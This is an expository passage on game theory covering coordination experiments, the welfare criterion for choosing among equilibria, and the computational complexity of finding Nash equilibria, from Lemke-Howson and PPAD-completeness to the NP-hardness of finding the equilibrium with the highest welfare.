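$$0.60 + 0.20 \times (\text{lowest effort in the group}) - 0.10 \times (\text{own effort}).$$

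If everyone chooses the same effort, nobody gains by changing alone. Working harder costs a player money without raising the minimum, and each step down saves 10 cents but loses 20 by lowering the minimum. The game therefore has seven pure equilibria, which pay each player from $0.70 at effort 1 to $1.30 at effort 7. Aiming for the best one is risky because a player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

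After each round the players learned the group's minimum. Crawford reports that efforts varied widely at first but soon fell, and by the tenth round 72% of players were choosing the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, so that choosing 7 could never pay less than another choice, and by the fifth round 96% chose it. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% of players were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds. The players had understood the game and had just seen the same group coordinate on 7, but most did not keep choosing it.

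Fixed pairs behaved very differently under the same payoffs, with 90% of players reaching the highest effort within seven rounds. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected the results of several such experiments:

| Players per group | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 in round five | Minimum of 1 in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
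| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

A simplified game from Crawford shows why group size matters. High effort yields 2 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise, while low effort always yields 1. High effort is worthwhile only if all the others choose it with probability above one half. Suppose each other player independently chooses it with probability 0.9. The chance that all the others do so is 0.9 in a pair, but $0.9^{15}$, or about 0.21, in a group of 16.

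Weber found a way around this by starting with two players and adding others until there were twelve. Several groups kept their minimum above 1, and some held it at 7, when newcomers had seen the group's earlier results. The minimum fell to 1 in every group whose newcomers had not seen those results and in every group that began with twelve players.

Giving people more rounds seems less effective. Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, varied the number of rounds and the stakes separately. Only 3 of 38 groups of four reached the best equilibrium in ten rounds, and 4 of 40 did in fifty. Raising the stakes fivefold made no clear difference either. Berninghaus and Ehrhart had reported in 1998 that one of six groups reached the best equilibrium in a ten-round game and five of six did in a 90-round game, but their experiment was smaller and their longer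 game also had lower stakes per round.

Devetag and Ortmann accept that the collapse is real, since several teams have replicated it, but they think coordination failure is the exception outside such bare settings. In a stag hunt that paid 1,000 for joint success and a safe 800 for playing alone, failure was widespread without communication and disappeared when both players could send messages. In another experiment, players played 75 stag hunts with changing payoffs and scrambled labels. In the last ten rounds, they chose the efficient action about 90% of the time, even where the safe action was risk-dominant.

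Riedl and co-authors found in experiments that welfare was 40 to 60% higher when players could choose whom to interact with, because high performers excluded low performers, who then raised their effort. Starmer and co-authors found that groups with close social ties were very likely to reach better equilibria. They attribute this mainly to what members expected of one another, not to greater concern for each other's payoffs.

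No single criterion accounts for all of this. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2009), in *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, found that payoff dominance explained players' initial choices in the van Huyck games better than risk dominance did, yet large groups then drifted to the worst equilibrium. In a related game where payoffs depended on the group's median effort, Crawford reports that nearly all groups settled at their first median. Predicting play therefore requires knowing the group's size and history as well as the payoffs. Someone who can recommend an equilibrium to the players is in a better position, but has to decide which one.

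### The case for the highest welfare

No other equilibrium Pareto-dominates the one with the highest welfare, since a dominating equilibrium would have a larger total payoff. The same is true of an equilibrium that maximises a weighted sum of payoffs with all weights positive. An outcome that is not an equilibrium may still dominate such an equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Zhang and colleagues add that maximising welfare can serve as a convention. If the hunters know that everyone always plays the welfare-maximising equilibrium, each can work it out separately and both will hunt stag. An experiment in Devetag and Ortmann's survey suggests that public advice can also coordinate players. Two players got 8 each if both took the risky action, a player who took it alone got 1, and a player who took the safe action always got 5. When the experimenter recommended the risky action and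 the players knew that everyone had received the same advice, they reached the efficient equilibrium.

Optimisation is also useful to someone who cannot influence the players but cares about the outcome. Suppose two players each pick one of $n$ colours and both get 1 if they match. For any set of $k$ colours, both players choosing evenly among them is an equilibrium, with a payoff of $1/k$ each. This gives $2^n - 1$ equilibria, more than a million when $n = 20$. Without listing them all, one can find the best and the worst and learn that each player's equilibrium payoff lies between 1/20 and 1. Zhang and colleagues recommend finding extreme equilibria in several directions, such as the best one for a particular player, to learn the range of possible outcomes.

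### The case against it

Maximising welfare may fail to select a single equilibrium. Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the concert and the other the film:

| | Concert | Film |
|---|---|---|
| **Concert** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Film** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Going to the concert together and going to the film together are both equilibria with a welfare of 3. If each friend breaks the tie in their own favour, they go to different places and get nothing. In the only other equilibrium, each friend goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. Their expected payoffs are equal but only 2/3 each, so both would prefer either of the other equilibria.

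A high total can also be divided unequally. The welfare criterion ranks an equilibrium with payoffs of 10 and 1 above one with payoffs of 5 each, and even this ranking depends on the units. A player's payoffs represent preferences between gambles, and multiplying them all by 3 leaves those preferences unchanged. If we do this for the second player, the equilibria stay the same, but the first now has payoffs of 10 and 3, for a total of 13, and the second has payoffs of 5 and 15, for a total of 20, so the ranking reverses. Rescaling doesn't affect payoff dominance, and it doesn't affect risk dominance because it multiplies both products of losses by the same factor. Adding payoffs makes most sense when they share a meaningful unit, such as money, or when someone has the authority to decide how much each player counts.

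The welfare of an equilibrium also doesn't reflect what happens if a player deviates from it. Suppose a hunter who hunts stag alone gets −1,000 instead of 0. The stag equilibrium still has the highest welfare, 8, but a hunter should now choose stag only if the other will do so with probability above 1002/1003, or about 99.9%, so a cautious adviser might recommend hare.

The objections about shares and units concern the choice of objective. Someone who accepts them can maximise a weighted sum or the worst-off player's payoff instead, but still has to search the set of equilibria for the best one. The objection about risk is more fundamental because it concerns payoffs that no player receives in the equilibrium.

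### How much the choice can matter

Before searching for the best equilibrium, it helps to know how much worse another might be. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) defines the price of anarchy as the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the highest welfare of any outcome in the game. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. Many authors use the reciprocals of both ratios.

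In the stag hunt the highest welfare is 8. The price of anarchy is 4/8 = 1/2 and the price of stability is 8/8 = 1, so the players can reach the highest welfare in equilibrium but may get only half of it. In the prisoner's dilemma version both ratios are 1/2. Any equilibrium will do there because there is only one, but it gives the players only half the highest welfare. These ratios make sense only when welfare is positive, and they can change when a constant is added to every payoff. Adding 10 to every payoff in the stag hunt leaves the equilibria unchanged but raises the price of anarchy from 1/2 to 24/28, or 6/7.

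It is sometimes possible to bound the price of anarchy without finding any equilibrium. Roughgarden's smoothness method starts from an outcome $x^*$ with the highest welfare, $\text{OPT}$. Let $W(x)$ be the welfare of the strategies $x$. We look for numbers $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu > -1$ such that, for all $x$,

$$\sum_i u_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}) \ge \lambda\,\text{OPT} - \mu\,W(x).$$

The term $u_i(x_i^*, x_{-i})$ is player $i$'s payoff after switching alone from $x$ to their part of $x^*$. If $x$ is a Nash equilibrium, no such switch is profitable, so the left side is at most $W(x)$. Hence $W(x) \ge \lambda\,\text{OPT} - \mu\,W(x)$, and rearranging gives

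$$W(x) \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,\text{OPT}.$$

For the stag hunt, $\lambda = 2$ and $\mu = 4$ satisfy the condition:

| Hunters' actions | Welfare $W$ | Sum of payoffs when each switches alone to stag | $2 \times 8 - 4W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stag | 8 | 8 | −16 |
| One stag, one hare | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both hare | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is never below the fourth. Mixed strategies need no separate check, because they only average these cases. Every equilibrium therefore has welfare of at least 3.2, which is 2/5 of the highest welfare. The bound is slightly loose, since the worst equilibrium has welfare 4.

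If a bound of this kind is close to 1, every equilibrium has nearly optimal welfare. Anagnostides and Sandholm point out that this happens in many games with a very large number of players, each of whom has little influence on the result. But an equilibrium can be hard to find even when all equilibria are good. In a three-player zero-sum game, for example, every outcome has the same welfare, yet finding an equilibrium is hard.

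## Finding some Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game

Linear programming finds an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, and it nearly works for a general-sum game too. Let $u$ be the highest expected payoff that the row player can get against the column player's strategy $y$, and let $v$ be the highest that the column player can get against $x$. Neither player can get more than this, so $(x, y)$ is an equilibrium exactly when

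$$x^{T}Ry + x^{T}Cy = u + v.$$

Let $x$ and $y$ be the players' mixed strategies, $A$ and $B$ their payoff matrices, and $u$ and $v$ their expected payoffs. In an equilibrium, no row gives the row player more than $u$, and no column gives the column player more than $v$. These constraints are linear. An equilibrium must also satisfy $x^\top (A + B) y = u + v$, where the left side is social welfare. In a zero-sum game, $A + B = 0$, so this reduces to the linear equation $u + v = 0$. In a general-sum game, the left side usually contains products of the two players' probabilities, so the constraints don't form a linear program.

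### Knowing the supports

The difficulty disappears if we know which actions each player uses. von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, works through this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Middle** | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

Suppose the row player mixes Middle and Bottom and the column player mixes both columns. Middle and Bottom must then give the row player the same expected payoff, so $2y_1 + 5y_2 = 6y_2$, which gives $y = (1/3, 2/3)$. Left and Right must give the column player the same expected payoff, so $2x_2 + 3x_3 = 4x_2$, which gives $x = (0, 3/5, 2/5)$. Against $y$, the row player's expected payoffs are 3 from Top, 4 from Middle and 4 from Bottom, so the row player cannot gain by switching to Top, and the pair is an equilibrium.

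In general, if the supports are the rows $I$ and the columns $J$, we need

$$\sum_{j \in J} R_{ij}\,y_j = u \ \text{ for } i \in I, \qquad \sum_{i \in I} C_{ij}\,x_i = v \ \text{ for } j \in J,$$

with "$\le$" instead of "$=$" for the unused rows and columns. The first set of constraints involves only $y$ and the second only $x$, and both are linear. With three players this no longer works, because each player's payoff multiplies the probabilities of the other two. Nash's original paper already contained a three-player game whose equilibria all have irrational probabilities, whereas a two-player game with whole-number payoffs always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions.

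Support enumeration is the method of trying one pair of supports after another. In most games, it only has to try supports of equal size. A game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy with $k$ actions in its support has more than $k$ best responses among the opponent's actions. If the row player mixes $k$ actions in equilibrium, all of them are best responses, so the column player must mix at least $k$, and the same holds with the players exchanged. The example has nine pairs of equal size, and three of them give equilibria:

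| Row player (Top, Middle, Bottom) | Column player (Left, Right) | Payoffs | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 3, 3 | 6 |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | (2/3, 1/3) | 3, 8/3 | 17/3 |
| (0, 3/5, 2/5) | (1/3, 2/3) | 4, 12/5 | 32/5 |

The other six fail. For example, Top and Bottom give the row player the same payoff only if the column player mixes evenly, but then each gives 3 and Middle gives 3.5.

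If both players have $n$ actions, there are $\binom{2n}{n} - 1$ pairs of supports of equal size. This is 251 for five actions each, 184,755 for ten, about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ for twenty and about $10^{29}$ for fifty. The inequalities for each player describe a many-sided solid, and examining only its corners reduces the number of cases from about $4^n$ to about $2.6^n$, which is still exponential. Solving for the probabilities is easy in each case, so the hard part is choosing the supports.

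### The Lemke-Howson algorithm

In 1964, Lemke and Howson published a method that moves from one pair of supports to the next instead of trying them all. It gives each action of each player a label. A pair of strategies has an action's label if the action has probability zero or is a best response to the opponent's strategy. The pair is an equilibrium exactly when it has every label, since a missing label means that a player gives positive probability to an action that is not a best response.

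The algorithm starts from an artificial point at which nobody plays anything. All probabilities are zero there, so the point has every label, but it is not a pair of strategies. We choose one label that may go missing, say Middle, and proceed as follows:

1. The row player takes up Middle. The best reply to Middle is Right, so Right now has its label twice, once because it is unused and once because it is a best response.
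2. Because one of the two is enough, the column player can take up Right. The best reply to Right is Bottom, which now has its label twice.
3. The row player shifts probability from Middle to Bottom until Left becomes as good as Right for the column player. This happens at (0, 3/5, 2/5).
4. The column player shifts probability from Right to Left until Middle becomes as good as Bottom for the row player. This happens at (1/3, 2/3).

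Middle is now a best response, so no label is missing, and the algorithm stops at the equilibrium with welfare 32/5. In a nondegenerate game, the choice of the first label determines every step. Each step needs only a small calculation, similar to a step of the simplex method for linear programming.

The path must end because there are finitely many corners and it never returns to an earlier stop. Each intermediate stop has exactly one duplicated label, and the path can leave by dropping either the row player's copy or the column player's. It arrives by one of these two routes and leaves by the other, so returning to that stop would require a third. The path can't return to the artificial point either, because only one step leads away from there when Middle is the missing label, and the path has already used it. It must therefore end at a different point with every label, which is an equilibrium.

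This argument proves that every nondegenerate two-player game has an equilibrium, without using Nash's theorem. It also shows that the number of equilibria is odd, because for a fixed missing label the paths pair up all the equilibria and the artificial point, making their total even. Degenerate games need a small, systematic change to the payoffs to break ties.

### Exponentially long paths

The argument doesn't limit the length of the path. In *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*, Savani and von Stengel (2006) constructed games in which the path is exponentially long whichever label is dropped first. Each player has $d$ actions, for even $d$, and the only equilibrium uses all of them. The path lengths follow the Fibonacci numbers. With ten actions each, the path takes between 68 and 1,596 steps, depending on the first label. The length of the shortest path grows roughly like $1.43^d$ and exceeds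 $10^{16}$ steps when each player has a hundred actions.

Support enumeration solves these games immediately if it tests the full supports first. Savani and von Stengel therefore constructed a second family, in which the column player has $2d$ actions and every equilibrium uses exactly $d$ of them. Only an exponentially small fraction of the sets of $d$ columns are used in an equilibrium. If we shuffle the columns, support enumeration tests about $0.7 \times 1.66^d$ supports on average, which is tens of billions at $d = 50$. The Lemke-Howson paths in this family are still exponentially long.

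Such games seem to be rare. *An experimental analysis of Lemke-Howson algorithm* (2008) found that the number of steps grew roughly like a polynomial of degree seven on games with uniformly random payoffs. With a modified version of the algorithm, the number grew only linearly. The long paths prove that Lemke-Howson is slow in the worst case, but another algorithm might still be fast on every game.

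### Why the task is probably not NP-hard

The usual evidence that a problem has no fast algorithm is a proof of NP-hardness, but such a proof is unlikely for finding a Nash equilibrium, because Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has one. Suppose a fast translation turned logical formulas into games, so that any equilibrium of the game revealed either a satisfying assignment or that none exists. The game for an unsatisfiable formula would still have an equilibrium. That equilibrium would be a short certificate that the formula is unsatisfiable, because anyone could repeat the translation, check the equilibrium and read off the answer. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) point out in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that this would imply NP = coNP, where coNP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose no-answers have short certificates. Most complexity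 theorists doubt that the two classes are equal.

The NP-hard best-equilibrium problem avoids this obstacle, because a game may have no equilibrium with high enough welfare.

Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class now called TFNP, which contains search problems whose solutions always exist and are easy to check. Because this class probably has no complete problems, Papadimitriou divided its problems in 1991 according to the argument that proves a solution exists. For Nash equilibria, the proof uses the same argument as the Lemke-Howson algorithm, that a path with a start must also have an end.

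The end-of-the-line problem states this in general form. Its input is two circuits, $S$ and $P$, that each map $n$-bit strings to $n$-bit strings. They define a graph on all $2^n$ strings, with an arrow from $a$ to a different string $b$ whenever $S(a) = b$ and $P(b) = a$. Each string has at most one arrow out and one in, so the graph consists of paths, cycles and isolated points. The string $00\ldots0$ has an arrow out but none in. The task is to find any other string where a path begins or ends.

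Such a string must exist, and we can check a proposed one by running the circuits a few times. We can find one by following the path from $00\ldots0$, but with a hundred bits that path may visit $2^{100}$ strings. A faster method would have to analyse the circuits, which are short, or search elsewhere in the graph.

PPAD (polynomial parity argument on directed graphs) is the class of search problems that reduce to end-of-the-line in polynomial time. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD because the strings can represent the vertices of Lemke-Howson paths, and the circuits can compute the algorithm's next and previous steps. The PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in PPAD, as the NP-complete problems are in NP.

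If P equals NP, every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, so the assumption that PPAD is hard is stronger than P ≠ NP. The evidence for it is that nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem. In addition, any algorithm that can only evaluate a function, without inspecting its description, provably needs exponential time to find the function's approximate fixed points.

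### The completeness proofs

Papadimitriou showed in the 1990s that finding approximate Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-complete. Brouwer's theorem states that every continuous function from a cube to itself maps some point to itself. Nash used this theorem to prove that equilibria exist, so finding an equilibrium is no harder than finding a fixed point. Papadimitriou conjectured that it is also no easier, but this was not proved until 2005.

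Daskalakis and colleagues start from a function on a three-dimensional cube whose fixed points give solutions of end-of-the-line. Three players with two actions each represent a point in the cube, whose coordinates are their probabilities of choosing their first actions. Other players compute the function. A simplified version of one of their building blocks shows how a game can add two numbers. Suppose two players choose their first actions with probabilities $a$ and $a'$, and we want a third player, the output, to choose its first action with probability $b = a + a'$. We add a helper whose expected payoff is $a + a'$ from its first action and $b$ from its second. The output player gets a payoff of 1 for choosing the same action as the helper.

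- If $b$ is less than $a + a'$, the helper plays the first action, so the output player does too and $b = 1$.
- If $b$ is more than $a + a'$, the helper plays the second action, so the output player does too and $b = 0$, which is impossible because $a + a'$ can't be negative.

In equilibrium, $b$ therefore equals $a + a'$, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. Other small groups of players subtract, multiply by constants and compare numbers. The final payoffs make the first three players match the output of the whole computation, so these players can be in equilibrium only at a fixed point. Comparisons are unreliable when the two numbers are equal, so the construction evaluates the function at many nearby points and averages the results.

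This game has many players, each affected by only a few others. The last step turns it into a three-player game in which each player acts for a group of the original ones. Finding an equilibrium of a three-player game to within a small error is therefore PPAD-complete. The error is allowed because the exact probabilities may be irrational.

Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved the two-player problem PPAD-complete as well, within a few months of Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou conjecturing that it had a polynomial-time algorithm. Many researchers had expected two players to be easier, because the constraints are linear once the supports are known.

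Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, also studied whether hard games are isolated exceptions. They showed that if an algorithm could solve every game in polynomial expected time after its payoffs were changed slightly at random, then randomised algorithms could solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. Unless such algorithms exist, there are whole neighbourhoods of hard games, even though games with entirely random payoffs seem to be easy.

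### Which equilibrium the algorithm returns

All these results concern the any-equilibrium problem. Support enumeration finds the best equilibrium only if it runs through all the supports. The Lemke-Howson algorithm offers one choice, the first label, and in von Stengel's game the outcome depends on it:

| First label to go missing | Welfare of the equilibrium found |
|---|---|
| Top, Bottom or Left | 6 |
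| Middle or Right | 32/5 |

No label leads to the equilibrium with welfare 17/3. In the stag hunt, starting with stag gives the stag equilibrium and starting with hare gives the hare equilibrium. Trying every label and keeping the best result would compare at most $m + n$ equilibria in a game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. The colour-matching game with 20 colours has 40 labels and more than a million equilibria.

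Restarting the algorithm from an equilibrium it has already found can lead to new ones. In von Stengel's game, restarting from the equilibrium at Top and Left with Middle as the missing label leads to the equilibrium with welfare 17/3. But Robert Wilson constructed a game with three actions per player in which every label leads from the artificial point to the same equilibrium. The other two equilibria are connected only to each other, so restarting never reaches them.

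Someone might want the equilibrium that the algorithm would return, but without following the whole path. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) proves that finding any of the equilibria the algorithm can return from its usual start is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and is probably much larger. The extra difficulty comes from having to find the end of one particular path. We can quickly check that a string is the end of some path, but there is no obvious short evidence that the path began at $00\ldots0$.

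The same is true of the tracing procedure, which Harsanyi and Selten used to select a single equilibrium. It starts with a simple game in which each player has one best action given their initial beliefs about the others. It then gradually changes the payoffs into those of the real game and follows the equilibrium as it moves. Goldberg and colleagues proved that finding the equilibrium the procedure selects is PSPACE-complete, even with two players. Finding the one equilibrium that a rule selects can therefore be much harder than finding an arbitrary one.

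In September 2026 Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, studied a less specific requirement. Every equilibrium of a nondegenerate game has an index of +1 or −1. If all payoffs are positive and the supports $I$ and $J$ have $k$ actions each, the index is

$$(-1)^{k+1} \times \text{the sign of } \det R_{IJ} \cdot \det C_{IJ},$$

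where $R_{IJ}$ and $C_{IJ}$ are the parts of the payoff tables that the players use. Pure equilibria always have index +1, and the indices of all equilibria add up to +1. The two ends of a Lemke-Howson path have opposite signs, and the artificial point counts as −1, so a path from there always leads to an equilibrium of index +1.

An equilibrium has index +1 exactly when we can make it the only equilibrium by adding actions that are not best replies to it. In many models where players gradually adjust their strategies, only equilibria of index +1 can be stable.

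Kontogiannis and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of index +1 in a nondegenerate two-player game is complete for PPADS. This class resembles PPAD, but a solution must be a string where a path ends, not one where another path begins. PPADS contains PPAD, and nobody has shown that the two are equal. With Middle as the missing label, von Stengel's game has one path from the artificial point to the equilibrium with welfare 32/5. Another path runs from the equilibrium with welfare 17/3 to the one with welfare 6. The three tasks accept different equilibria:

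| Task | Accepted in von Stengel's game (by welfare) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Find any equilibrium | 6, 17/3 or 32/5 | PPAD-complete |
| Find one of index +1 | 6 or 32/5 | PPADS-complete |
| Find one that Lemke-Howson reaches from the artificial point | 6 or 32/5, depending on the first label | PSPACE-complete |

None of these requirements involves welfare. Both pure equilibria of the stag hunt have index +1, so the index doesn't separate the good one from the bad one. It can even exclude the best equilibrium, as in this game:

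| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |

Top with Left and Bottom with Right are pure equilibria, each with a welfare of 9. In the third equilibrium, the row player chooses Top with probability 2/3 and the column player chooses Left with probability 1/3. Each player's expected payoff is 14/3, so the welfare is 28/3, or about 9.3. This is the highest welfare of the three, but the equilibrium has index −1, so the Lemke-Howson algorithm never reaches it from the artificial point, whichever label we choose.

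## Finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest welfare

In the game at the end of the previous section, one pass through the table is enough to find the two pure equilibria and the cell with the highest welfare, which is not an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the highest welfare is mixed, so this pass does not find it. For a game written out as a table, the hard part is therefore searching through the mixed equilibria.

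### Averages of equilibria

The equilibria of the stag hunt do not form a convex set, unlike those of a zero-sum game. At the midpoint of the two pure equilibria, each hunter hunts stag with probability 1/2. Hunting stag then yields 2 on average and hunting hare yields 2.5, so each hunter would switch to hare. The feasible set of a linear program contains the midpoint of any two of its points, so no linear program has exactly the equilibria of this game as its feasible set.

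Welfare isn't linear in the players' probabilities either. It is 8 and 4 at the two pure equilibria, but 4.5 at their midpoint, where a linear function would be 6. This second obstacle is easy to remove because welfare in equilibrium equals $u + v$, the sum of the two players' highest available payoffs, which is linear in $u$ and $v$. For a fixed pair of supports, one linear program then finds the best equilibrium with those supports, but there are exponentially many pairs to try.

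If we include $u$ and $v$ among the variables, the smallest convex set that contains all the equilibria has only equilibria at its corners, and the maximum of $u + v$ is always reached at a corner. A linear program over this set would therefore find the best equilibrium. But finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can produce a usable description of the set unless P equals NP.

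### Gilboa and Zemel's reduction

Gilboa and Zemel proved their threshold question NP-hard by translating the committee problem into a game. The committee problem is to decide whether a company with $n$ employees can form a committee of $k$ with no incompatible pair. In the game, each player either nominates an employee or guesses whom the other player nominates.

- If both nominate the same employee, each gets $1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon = 1/(nk)$. If they nominate two compatible employees, each gets 1. If the two are incompatible, both get 0.
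- If one player guesses the other's nomination correctly, the guesser gets $k$ and the other loses $nk^2$. A wrong guess gives both players 0.
- If both guess, both get 0.

If a suitable committee exists, both players can nominate each of its members with probability $1/k$, and each player's expected payoff is then $1 + \varepsilon/k$. A guess is correct with probability $1/k$ and yields 1 on average, and nominating an outsider yields at most 1, so neither player gains by switching to either.

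Conversely, suppose some equilibrium gives each player at least $1 + \varepsilon/k$. The heavy penalty for being guessed keeps guesses very rare. A player who nominated fewer than $k$ employees would nominate one of them with probability about $1/(k-1)$ or more, and guessing that employee would give the opponent a higher payoff than any nomination could. Both players therefore nominate at least $k$ employees. A nomination can give more than 1 only when the other player makes the same one, and its average payoff reaches $1 + \varepsilon/k$ only if the other player makes it with probability at least $1/k$. So both players nominate the same $k$ employees with probability $1/k$ each, and these employees must all be compatible, because any incompatible pair would push the payoffs below the threshold.

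### Conitzer and Sandholm's reduction

Conitzer and Sandholm start from satisfiability and obtain a game in which the good equilibria are far better than the bad one. Take a formula with $n$ variables. Both players have the same actions: one for each literal (a variable or its negation), one for each variable, one for each clause, and one extra action, $f$. The game treats the players alike, so it is enough to list one player's payoffs:

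| Own action | Against a literal | Against a variable or clause | Against $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | $n-1$, or $n-4$ if the two literals contradict each other | $n-4$ | 0 |
| Variable | $n$, or 0 if the literal belongs to this variable | $n-4$ | 0 |
| Clause | $n$, or 0 if the literal occurs in this clause | $n-4$ | 0 |
| $f$ | $n-1$ | $n-1$ | $\varepsilon$ |

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Both players do well if they choose literals that don't contradict each other. A player profits from choosing a variable if the opponent rarely picks either of its literals, and from choosing a clause if the opponent's literals leave it false. A player who chooses $f$ gets $n-1$ unless the other player also chooses $f$, in which case both get $\varepsilon$.

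Conitzer and Sandholm's example is the formula "($x_1$ or not $x_2$) and (not $x_1$ or $x_2$)", which is true when both variables have the same value. With two variables, four literals, two clauses and $f$, each player has nine actions. These are the row player's payoffs, with the four identical columns for variables and clauses merged into one:

| | $x_1$ | not $x_1$ | $x_2$ | not $x_2$ | Any variable or clause | $f$ |
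|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$x_1$** | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| **not $x_1$** | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| **$x_2$** | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| **not $x_2$** | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| **Variable 1** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| **Variable 2** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| **Clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$"** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| **Clause "not $x_1$ or $x_2$"** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
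| **$f$** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $\varepsilon$ |

The game has three equilibria. In one, both players mix evenly between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which corresponds to making both variables true. In another, both mix evenly between "not $x_1$" and "not $x_2$". Each player gets 1 in these two equilibria. In the third, both choose $f$ and get $\varepsilon$.

To check the first equilibrium, we average the columns for $x_1$ and $x_2$. The two negated literals give −1/2 and every other row gives 1, so neither player gains by switching. Now suppose the players mix evenly between $x_1$ and "not $x_2$", which corresponds to making $x_1$ true and $x_2$ false. They still get 1 each, but this assignment violates the second clause. The row for that clause gives 2 against both literals, so each player would switch to it.

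### Why there are no other equilibria

The same reasoning works for every formula. If an assignment satisfies the formula, suppose both players choose each of its $n$ true literals with probability $1/n$. Their choices never contradict each other, so each player gets $n-1$. A player who switches to the negation of one of these literals gets less on average, because it sometimes contradicts the other player's choice. Switching to a variable gives 0 with probability $1/n$ and $n$ otherwise, for an average of $n-1$. Switching to a clause gives at most $n-1$ on average, because every clause contains at least one of the true literals. Switching to $f$ gives exactly $n-1$.

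Both players choosing $f$ is also an equilibrium, because any other reply to $f$ pays 0. Conitzer and Sandholm rule out everything else in six steps:

1. If one player always chooses $f$, the other's only best reply is $f$. In any other equilibrium, both players therefore choose something else at least some of the time.
2. Consider the cases where neither player chooses $f$. The two payoffs then add up to at most $2n-2$, and to at most $2n-4$ if either player chooses a variable or a clause. If such choices ever occurred, at least one player would average less than $n-1$ in these cases and would gain by replacing all their other actions with $f$. So the players use only literals and $f$.
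3. Against an opponent who uses only literals and $f$, the action $f$ pays at least as much as any literal, and strictly more if the opponent sometimes chooses $f$. If one player ever used $f$, the other would therefore always use it, and step 1 would apply. So the players use only literals.
4. No pair of literals pays a player more than $n-1$. If a player gave the two literals of some variable a total probability below $1/n$, the opponent could choose that variable and average more than $n-1$. So each variable's literals get a total of exactly $1/n$.
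5. If the players ever contradicted each other, both would average less than $n-1$ and would prefer $f$. So for each variable both players use the same single literal, and together these literals form an assignment.
6. If this assignment left a clause false, choosing that clause would pay $n$. So the assignment satisfies the formula.

The best equilibrium therefore has welfare $2n-2$ if the formula is satisfiable and $2\varepsilon$ if it isn't, so a fast method for finding that equilibrium would also give a fast method for deciding satisfiability.

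The number $2n-2$ is also the highest total payoff in any cell of the table. Finding this number takes one pass through the table, but deciding whether any equilibrium reaches it is NP-hard. The price of stability is the best equilibrium's share of the highest possible welfare, and it is NP-hard to distinguish a game where this share is 1 from one where it is $\varepsilon/(n-1)$.

### No guaranteed fraction of the best welfare

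Even finding an equilibrium with a fixed fraction of the highest welfare, such as half, is hard, because the payoff $\varepsilon$ can be made very small. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm always returned an equilibrium with at least one thousandth of the highest equilibrium welfare. For a formula with ten variables, we could set $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If the formula is satisfiable, the best equilibrium is worth 18, so the algorithm must return one worth at least 0.018. If it isn't, the only equilibrium is worth 0.002. We could therefore determine whether the formula is satisfiable from the welfare of the equilibrium the algorithm returns.

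With a suitable choice of $\varepsilon$, the same argument rules out any other positive fraction, even one that shrinks as the game grows. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the best welfare, or even estimate the best welfare to within such a factor, whether or not it finds an equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm's proof also shows the same hardness for maximizing the payoff of the worse-off player or of one particular player.

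A guaranteed fraction of the best welfare makes sense only if payoffs can't be negative. Suppose an algorithm guaranteed half the best welfare even for games with negative payoffs, and returned an equilibrium worth 10 when the best was worth 12. Subtracting 5 from every payoff would leave the equilibria unchanged but reduce these values to 0 and 2, so the algorithm would have to return a better equilibrium. Repeating this would force the result towards the optimum, so the guarantee would be much stronger than half. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, the lowest payoff is 0 when $n$ is at least 4, because $n-4$ is then not negative. Satisfiability remains NP-hard for formulas with at least four variables, so the proof can leave out smaller formulas.

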